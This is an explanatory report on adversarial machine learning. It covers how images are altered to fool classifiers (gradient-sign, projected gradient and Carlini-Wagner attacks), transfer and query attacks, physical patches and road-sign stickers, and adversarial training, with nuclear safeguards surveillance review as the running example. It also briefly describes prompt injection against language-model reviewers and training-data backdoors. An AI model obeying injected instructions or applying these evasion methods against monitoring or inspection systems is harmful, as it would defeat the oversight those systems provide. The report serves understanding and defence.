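# Deceiving automated review and computer vision systems, and detecting the deception

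## What counts as deceiving an automated reviewer?

Automated review is the use of software to clear, flag, score or rank submitted items, whether or not a person is also involved. Email providers use it to filter spam, government agencies to match applicants' faces to their identity documents, and nuclear inspectors to search surveillance footage for movements of fuel. Deceiving the reviewer means deliberately preparing an input so that the software gets it wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. If the software fails on a photograph that happens to be foggy, that is an ordinary error, because nobody intended it.

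### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most automated reviewers contain a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled to assign each input to a class. For example, a classifier might look for spent fuel casks, the heavy containers that hold used reactor fuel. It takes in a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of every pixel and produces a score, perhaps between 0 and 1, that is meant to be high when the image shows a cask. The software labels the image "cask" if the score is at or above a threshold set by the operator, such as 0.5, and "no cask" otherwise. An attacker tries to push the score across this threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more casks but produces more false alarms, which are ordinary items that a reviewer flags, while raising it produces more misses, which are real targets or deceptive items that a reviewer fails to flag.

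A review system may then use the label to clear the item without human review, pass it to a person, or rank it among others so that people start with the highest scores. Some systems also have a middle band for uncertain items. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords) that sends the inputs it marks uncertain to security analysts. The harm from a wrong label depends on this routing. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while nobody checks a phishing page that the software clears.

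### Surveillance review in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry them out worldwide, and inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, do so in the EU. Cameras record what happens between their visits. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, 2022) reports that the IAEA maintained over 1,300 cameras in 2021. Cameras and radiation detectors can also follow a long operation in place of an inspector. The IAEA gives the example of refuelling a light water reactor, which can take weeks. Inspectors review the data on site or over a secure link to the agency, and check whether the operator did what it had declared.

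Inspectors at some facilities need several person-days to review one month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, therefore proposed software that finds relevant objects and flags relevant activities. Their model located spent fuel casks in 475 surveillance images with a mean average precision of 92.9%. This measure is high only if a model finds most of the casks, places them correctly and seldom reports one that is not there. A second model, which processed video clips, had some early success in indicating when a cask entered or left a storage pool. The team planned to run such models on footage as it arrived at headquarters, so that the results would be ready when an inspector began a review.

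Euratom inspectors are starting to use a tool of this kind. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), an announcement from the European Commission's science service, says the tool reduces the events needing focused manual review in a six-month period by 98%, from 700 to 11. This is the developer's own figure, and it measures workload. The announcement adds that the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no count of missed events to support this. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of an expert workshop, states that AI can neither replace inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions. But inspectors can judge only the events they look at, and someone who wanted to hide a transfer of fuel would try to place it among the 689 that the tool had screened out.

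### Counting what gets through

Measuring how much deception goes undetected requires counting deceptive and ordinary items separately. The numbers in the table are invented. Software screens all 10,000 incoming items, and a person examines only those it flags.

| | Deceptive items | Ordinary items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Software clears | 10 (misses) | 9,405 | 9,415 |
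| Software flags | 90 | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Person clears after a flag | 10 | 480 | 490 |
| Person upholds the flag | 80 | 15 | 95 |

The base rate, the share of submitted items that are deceptive, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The software misses 10 of the 100 deceptive items, a miss rate of 10%, and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, a rate of 5%. The escape rate, the share of deceptive items that pass both the software and the person, is 20% because the person wrongly clears another 10.

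A low base rate makes these figures hard to interpret. When 1% of items are deceptive, only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. If the base rate were 0.1%, the same software would produce 9 correct flags and about 500 false alarms. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because at the 1% base rate, software that cleared every item would be right 99% of the time and miss all the deception. In safeguards the base rate is presumably far below either figure, so an inspector may check flags for years without finding one attempt at concealment.

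Unlike an ordinary measurement error, the miss rate is also something an attacker can change. A developer who measures a 10% miss rate on last year's deceptive items has learned how the software performs on those items. An attacker who studies the software and submits only what it is likely to miss can raise the rate, possibly to nearly 100%.

### Three kinds of deceptive input

The first kind is a real item that someone has slightly altered. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States applied a known attack to some pictures of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. A highly accurate trained model misclassified every altered picture, although the changes were invisible to the human eye. Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in slides also titled *Deep Deception*, used the same attack to change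 the label "hyperboloid cooling tower" to its opposite. The researchers altered image files in both demonstrations, so the results apply most directly to an attacker who can reach a picture between the camera and the software, and much less to one who can only rearrange the scene in front of the lens.

When an item is fabricated or staged, the classifier may be right about what the image shows, but the claim that comes with the item is false. A person in a good mask really does present the face that the mask depicts. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a person), or held up pictures of somebody else. The figure counts only the attempts that the company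 noticed, so it doesn't show what share went undetected. According to federal prosecutors, one man did get through, using wigs and fake driver's licences in a fraud scheme worth 2.5 million dollars.

Sensor records can be false in the same way. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, note that safeguards make limited use of the data that nuclear operators collect for their own purposes, partly because it is hard to be sure that no one has tampered with them. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that people can also unplug or block safeguards cameras, by accident or on purpose. Obstruction alone does not count as deception here, because it leaves a gap that inspectors can ask about, whereas a successful fabrication leaves a record that looks complete.

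Finally, an item may carry instructions for the software that reads it. This is called prompt injection, and it works on language models because they receive the document under review and their operator's instructions as one stream of text. An author can add a sentence to a document, hoping that the model will treat it as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect when it comes from a third party through material that the model reads, and they cite demonstrations in which injected text made models summarise sources wrongly or suppress information. A cask detector is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it does not carry out instructions. The categories can overlap. A genuine manuscript with an added command is also an altered item, but the alteration works because of what it means to the model.

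All of these attacks take place after the model is finished. Corrupting a model's training data is a separate problem, outside the subject of this report. Wendt (2022), in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, distinguishes evasion, which alters the item under review, from subversion, which alters the model during its creation. In his example of subversion, researchers added a small yellow rectangle to pictures of stop signs in the training set and labelled them as speed limit signs. The finished model was then likely to misread any stop sign with such a rectangle on it. Protection against subversion has to begin before any review takes place, with the people who assemble the training data.

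### The attacker's position

How hard it is to deceive a reviewer depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) treats the contest as a game, which requires specifying the moves open to each side and what each side gains or loses from each outcome. The two sides need not have exactly opposite interests. A defender usually wants to minimize errors of every kind, while an attacker may benefit only from particular ones. For example, someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building needs it to mistake him for a person with access, not for another stranger. In automated review, the attacker usually wants the system to miss something, but may also want false alarms, for instance to overwhelm inspectors with useless flags or to get a rival's submission rejected.

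In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack he does not, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Often he has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its exact parameters. In an adaptive attack, he designs the attack knowing the defence it must pass. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a test against the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than it appears to. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned on the real system.

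The number of tries matters most when the attacker starts with little knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make against an online service that answers anyone, but much harder for a nuclear operator, whose footage goes to a review room in Luxembourg or Vienna. The operator presumably never sees a score, and may learn that an attempt failed only when inspectors come to ask about it.

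Laboratory work often limits how much an attacker may change an input. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. Real attackers face other limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes several possibilities: the change may have to be undetectable by a human, it may be of any size as long as it preserves the content, or the attacker may be free to submit anything that a person would take for a real input.

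These rules depend on whether a person must be fooled too, and if so, which person. A crude, visible alteration is enough if nobody examines the items that the software clears, but not if an inspector looks at the same image. A phishing page has to get past the detector and still convince its victim. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The analysis shows that real attackers can manage with simple methods, but better attacks may have gone unseen because the sample left out pages that the detector had cleared with confidence.

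### Early history

Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on deceiving machine learning systems to a theoretical study by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the first practical target was the spam filter. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that one learning filter could find the words that would get a spam message past another. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) studied the same weakness, as did Lowd and Meek, whose "good word" attacks added harmless words to outweigh the suspicious ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) also lists early work on fake fingerprints that fooled biometric readers. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers showed that more complex models could be fooled too, though many had hoped these models would resist such attacks. Biggio and colleagues used gradients, which indicate how a small change in each input number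 would change the model's output, first to poison training data and then to evade trained classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues independently found ways to evade deep neural networks for images and coined the term "adversarial example". The image results drew so much attention that later surveys often date the field from 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning* corrects this mistake, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) had already traced the field back to research on the security of older learning algorithms. As large language models have spread, attackers have returned to text, particularly through prompt injection.

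## How can a small change to an image make a classifier wrong?

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simple classifier that multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a 1,000-pixel image by a weight, then adds the results to produce a score. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, so brightening some pixels raises the score and brightening others lowers it. The classifier reports a cask if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose an image of a cask scores 0.6, and an attacker wants the classifier to miss the cask without changing any pixel's brightness by more than 0.02. That is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and few people would notice it.

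Moving a pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its weight (brighter if the weight is positive, darker if it is negative) raises the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the attacker does this to all 1,000 pixels, the score rises by 0.2. Moving them all the opposite way lowers it by 0.2, so the cask scores 0.4 and the software misses it. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide each pixel's direction, most of the effects cancel. The sum of 1,000 random plus and minus ones is typically about √1,000, or 32, away from zero, so the score moves by only 32 × 0.0002, or about 0.006. That is too little to change the label, even though each pixel still moves by 0.02.

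*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument in general form. With n pixels, weights of average size m and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, aligned changes move the score by ε·m·n, while random changes move it by roughly ε·m·√n. Aligned changes are therefore about √n times as effective, or 32 times for 1,000 pixels and 1,000 times for a million. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photo correctly and still fail on an image altered by a much fainter, calculated pattern. It is also why training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of the permitted size, and it still misclassified 86.2% of deliberately altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

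### Following the gradient

A neural network consists of many layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step. No pixel has a fixed weight, because the effect of brightening it depends on the rest of the image. But an attacker who has the network can calculate the gradient for a given image, which is a list of slopes showing how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Developers use the same calculation in training, when they adjust the weights θ to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to raise the loss.

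The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus at each one. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker gains most by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed, even where the gradient is small. For the 1,000-pixel classifier, the formula gives the attack worked out above. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker instead subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label.

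A single step greatly increased the error rates of networks in 2014. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.25, the error rate of a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that read all ten digits gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%, so flagging low-confidence answers would not have caught them. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for ordinary photographs, a change of 0.007 was enough to alter the label of the researchers' demonstration picture. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for ε from 2 to 32. A larger ε hardly improves the attack, presumably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide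 to what happens further away.

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. Attackers often start at a random point within the range and repeat the search from several others.

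This search may not find the worst permitted image, because the loss can rise and fall irregularly between images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They ran the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The altered images it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiment makes this plausible, and the method has become a standard test, but they acknowledged that gradients might miss an isolated image with a much higher loss.

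### The smallest change that flips the label

Both methods set a limit and look for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) = t

C(x′) is the label that the classifier gives to the altered image, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. The difficulty is that the label either is t or is not, which gives a search along slopes nothing to follow. The attack therefore replaces the condition with a penalty f:

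minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

A common choice for f is the margin by which the highest-scoring other label leads t, counted as zero once t is ahead. The attacker tries several values of the constant c and keeps the smallest change that works, because the search barely changes the image and leaves the label correct if c is too small, and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar formula in the first work on adversarial images, but Carlini and Wagner compared different penalties and found that the choice can greatly affect the attack's success.

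Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for three measures of the size of a change. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is the number of pixels changed. The attack on the 1,000-pixel classifier has an L∞ size of 0.02, an L2 size of about 0.63 and an L0 size of 1,000. A sticker in one corner would have a small L0 size and a large L∞ size. A claim that a model withstands changes up to some ε therefore means little unless the measure is given, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that none of the three matches what people notice.

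In one extreme case, researchers made a network misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file can record. They also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, in which a developer trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, hoping the second will be harder to fool. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded every time. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a better one may exist.

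### Sandia's uranium cylinders

Farley and Katinas used Carlini and Wagner's method in the Sandia demonstration on uranium hexafluoride cylinders. The images came from Limbo, a dataset that Sandia built because publicly available images of safeguards equipment are rare. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall report in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* that Limbo contains both real and computer-generated images. Sandia National Laboratories (2021) had planned a million labeled images of two types of container, and a set of matching adversarial examples. Limbo shows the cylinders in many orientations and includes distractor images that a model might confuse with them.

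Farley and Katinas fooled the model on every altered picture in one attack, and they also successfully attacked segmented images, which contain more than one object of interest. Such images are closer to a real storage area than a picture of a single cylinder is, and the result suggests that an attacker doesn't have to target one object at a time.

Carlini and Wagner's search has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it can keep enlarging the change until the label flips. Its 100% success rate is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, and it matters more that the changes remained invisible. The cooling-tower slides by Farley, Gastelum and Shead show that the method also works in reverse. The model correctly labelled an image as not being a cooling tower, then reported one after the image was altered.

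Farley and Katinas demonstrated a countermeasure that checks images using the fast Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns ranging from broad to very fine. A photograph of a large smooth object such as a cylinder consists mostly of broad patterns. Changes made pixel by pixel tend to add fine ones, so an altered image can stand out in the transform even when it looks normal on a screen. The check can flag an image as suspicious, but it does not restore the correct label. An attacker who knows about the check can try to find a change that keeps the fine patterns close to normal, though this is harder and not necessarily impossible.

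### Attacking a model from outside

Inspectors would not normally give a facility operator a copy of their model, and the operator cannot calculate the model's gradient without one. The usual way around this is to train a substitute model on similar images, find changes that fool it, and submit the altered images to the real system. Kegelmeyer warns in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, another Sandia paper, that an adversary can copy a publicly deployed model and study the copy in private for weaknesses. If the model stays private, images of the same subject may be enough to train a substitute. A public dataset such as Limbo helps developers who have too few pictures of cylinders, but it also gives attackers images they can use to train a substitute.

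Substitutes work because altered images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network and then showed them to a much simpler model. The simpler model gave the same wrong label for 54.6% of the digits that the deep network got wrong. When both models were wrong, they agreed 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a pattern aligned with one model's weights is partly aligned with the other's.

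The alignment is only partial, and transfer is less reliable than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. It classified 46% of images correctly when they attacked it directly and 64% when the altered images were made using another network. An attacker can compensate by altering the image well past the point where the substitute changes its answer. Carlini and Wagner made such high-confidence examples on an unprotected network and used them to fool a distilled one.

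An attacker who can submit images to the 1,000-pixel classifier and see the scores could also submit the original, then change one pixel at a time and note whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 queries he would know the direction of every weight. This would take far too long on a real network, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Practical methods instead estimate the slope from changes to many pixels at once. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has the label he wants and gradually make it more like the one he needs to submit, while keeping the label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists transfer, query-based methods and gradient estimation as the main techniques for black-box attacks.

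### Why such images exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks make these mistakes because they are too linear. On their account, many tiny changes add up in a network just as they do in the 1,000-pixel classifier, because designers choose components that behave almost like plain weighted sums, which are easier to train. Earlier researchers had instead attributed the mistakes to the networks' complexity. They thought training left small, irregular pockets of error among the correct answers, and that attackers found them.

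Several of their results support this. The one-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, and it works. When they moved an image steadily in the attack direction, the wrong answers persisted over a wide range, which would be odd if errors lay in small pockets. They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks, which should cancel out the quirks of individual networks, but the error rate was still 91.1% on images altered to fool the whole group. A different type of network, which responds only to inputs close to familiar patterns, misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly to new images.

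*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces, and the study computed where a network passes from one piece to the next as an image changes along a straight line. If local linearity explained the attack, the original and altered images should usually lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network crossed more boundaries in the attack direction than in a random direction. The study concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. Mądry and colleagues also found damaging changes that ran partly against the gradient at the original image, which a strictly linear model would not allow. These results rule out the strict version of the theory. But a one-step attack needs only a steady climb, which a line made of many short straight pieces can still have.

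Another explanation is that the network learns to use patterns that people ignore or cannot see, such as faint textures, because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label. If a faint texture occurs more often in pictures of casks than in other pictures, using it makes the network more accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker can then remove the texture, or add it to a picture of something else, without changing anything a person would regard as part of a cask.

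The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training images so that a network mistook them for another class, such as a dog for a cat, and then relabelled them with the mistaken class. To a person, each altered dog still looked like a dog with the wrong label. But a new network trained only on these images recognised unaltered cats far more often than chance, so the alterations must have added patterns typical of real cats. This also accounts for transfer, since different networks trained on the same task would learn the same useful patterns. Not every adversarial change necessarily consists of such patterns.

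In their survey *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) likewise trace the problem to a mismatch between how people and networks reach decisions. They point out that these alterations don't fool people, so a correct way of classifying the images must exist, and that a large enough network could in principle represent it. Training doesn't find it because the training data don't distinguish the patterns people use from other patterns.

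The two explanations are compatible, since one is about how small changes add up and the other is about which changes matter, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem lay only in the building blocks, a less linear design might fix it. If networks rely on patterns that truly predict the label, a new design or more photographs of the same kind will not stop them from doing so, and the developer has to change what training rewards.

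### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does this by attacking the network while it learns. The goal, as Mądry and colleagues wrote it, is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, for example all those of at most ε per pixel. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss on an image. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst loss low on average over the training images. In practice, the developer alters each batch of images with projected gradient descent, trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this with new attacks as the network changes. If the worst loss became small on every training image, no permitted change could fool the network on those images. But the developer can only estimate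 the worst loss by running an attack, so the result depends on how good the attack is.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler version, in which half the training objective came from one-step attacks. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. They tested with the same kind of attack they had used in training, and the network's remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues trained on the stronger attack and reached more than 89% accuracy under attack on digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

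*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a network can also overfit to the attack it trains on. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At moderate perturbation budgets (ε), networks trained on a one-step attack did almost as well as those trained on ten-step attacks. At the largest budget, the one-step networks got 0% right under a strong test and the ten-step networks got 4.1%, both too low to be useful in practice. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of ten-step networks fell from 47% to 11% as ε rose through four levels, so the size of ε matters at least as much as the training method.

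Computing time is one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training. With a ten-step attack, each weight update requires ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. They also need more data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has released code for training robust CIFAR-10 models on large sets of synthetic images, along with scaling laws for choosing efficient settings.

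### How robust are the best models?

Most researchers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and RobustBench publishes a leaderboard of the results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each test and the highest accuracy any ordinary model has reached on the same images without an attack.

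| Test images | Largest permitted change | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 size of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

This is a large improvement on the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. But AutoAttack still finds a successful change for about one in five of the CIFAR-10 images that the most robust models classify correctly when unaltered, at 8/255, and for about the same share on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could only lower the models' measured accuracy under attack.

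The last column somewhat overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared only models with the same design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the test. Recent methods have not removed this loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a method that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. The method raised the robust accuracy of one small network by about five points, but the paper still describes a modest loss on unaltered images as a common trade-off.

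This trade-off is awkward for automated review, where the base rate is usually low. A 6-point loss of accuracy means 600 more errors in every 10,000 ordinary images, even if no one attacks the system. An inspectorate might accept that to avoid missing a diversion of nuclear fuel, but an email provider probably would not. If the threat is someone altering files between the camera and the software, authenticating the files may be a better first step because it doesn't reduce accuracy.

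Robust accuracy also measures resistance only to the changes included in the test. An attacker who can crop the image, blur it or place an object in the scene is not bound by a limit of 4/255 per pixel. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result, however strong the attack. But Trusov and colleagues note that these defences reduce accuracy, require heavy computation, and cover only small changes under a measure chosen in advance. The leaderboard covers only models that assign images to classes. Models that read images and text together also compute their answers from pixel values, so an attacker with access to one can use the same gradient methods to try to make it produce a sentence of his choice.

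## Does the deception survive a camera and a real scene?

The attacks described so far edit an image file. Someone who cannot access the file has to change the scene in front of the lens, for example by repainting an object, putting up a sign or wearing a printed shirt. The pattern then has to pass through the camera before it reaches the classifier.

Much of a deceptive pattern can be lost between the original design and the camera's image. Printers reproduce colours inexactly. Distance shrinks a pattern, an oblique angle squashes it, shade and glare change its brightness, and movement blurs it. Many cameras also compress their images by discarding fine detail, where pixel-by-pixel changes tend to be. On video, the pattern may have to work in nearly every frame.

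A shift of one pixel would spoil the attack on the 1,000-pixel classifier, which works by changing each pixel's value in the direction of that pixel's weight. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, each change lands on the neighbouring pixel. Assuming that neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the changes then match the weights only by chance, and their effect on the score drops from 0.2 to about 0.006. Real networks are less sensitive to small shifts, but the same problem appeared in early physical tests. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues fooled a classifier with altered images that they had printed and photographed almost straight on, but other researchers found that such images often stopped working when the viewpoint changed.

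### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise over x′ the average over v of [ log P(y\* | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

x is the object's original surface, x′ is the altered surface, and v is one way of turning a surface into a camera image, with a particular distance, angle, lighting and printing error. P(y\* | v(x′)) is the classifier's probability for the label the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible differences d, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

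At each step the attacker samples a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each and changes the surface according to their average. Changes that help in one view and hurt in another mostly cancel out, while those that help in most views accumulate. But a wider range of views generally requires larger changes, which make the pattern easier for people to notice.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method in a white-box attack by 3D-printing a turtle with a surface designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. They then took 100 photographs while walking around the turtle and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled one in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

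The simulated views included every rotation and ranged from half to double the normal brightness, but the greatest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. The method isn't guaranteed to work outside the simulated range, so the results provide little evidence about whether the turtle would fool the classifier from across a room.

### Patches and clothing

With a patch, an attacker doesn't have to alter the target object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore everything else in the picture. They made one that would be classified as a toaster, and when they put it on a table, the VGG16 network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. That figure comes from one demonstration photograph and is not a success rate. The sticker does not depend on a particular scene, so one person could design it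 and others could download and print it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a similar patch used against automatic check-outs, which identify goods by camera.

Unlike a patch lying flat on a table, a patch on clothing wrinkles when the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added these wrinkles to the simulated views. They filmed people in shirts with a checkerboard print, measured how the corners of the squares moved between frames, and used the measurements to distort their pattern during the search. The finished shirt evaded YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. An earlier patch that had worked on stiff cardboard succeeded only 18% of the time when printed on a shirt.

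Modelling the cloth made a large difference, but the shirt still gives little protection from a surveillance camera. A wearer missed in 57% of frames would be detected in the other 43%, and one clear frame may be enough to raise an alert. Xu and colleagues also observed that attacks transfer between detectors much less well in the physical world than in digital tests. The shirt was designed for one known detector, and a real wearer often won't know which detector is running.

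More recent patches may do better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success against driving detectors with printed patches that were optimised on two detectors at once. But many benchmarks use a fixed set of photographs, which makes them weak evidence about moving cameras. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that such tests cannot vary the viewpoint or the camera's path for the same patch in the same scene.

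### Road signs and production cars

Researchers have studied road signs more than most physical targets, because a car that misses a stop sign can cause a crash. A hiding attack uses stickers on a real sign to keep the car from detecting it, while an appearing attack uses a poster that the car mistakes for a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but a result from one system doesn't show how common the weakness was.

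Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt the three published attacks that had seemed most likely to work on unknown systems, and designed each on two public detectors. Some of the cars recognise only stop signs or only speed limits, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, detector and pair. The researchers tried each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it was needed.

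Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two succeeded on every run, both by hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to other models. The papers' figures were also poor predictors of which attack would work. One of the two successes came from an attack with a reported rate of 18.9%, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on all four cars.

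Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough to defeat it. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the car could detect and remember a sign, and an attack works with probability p at each:

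chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time but makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. Both attacks would have a success rate of 50% if researchers reported the average over all distances.

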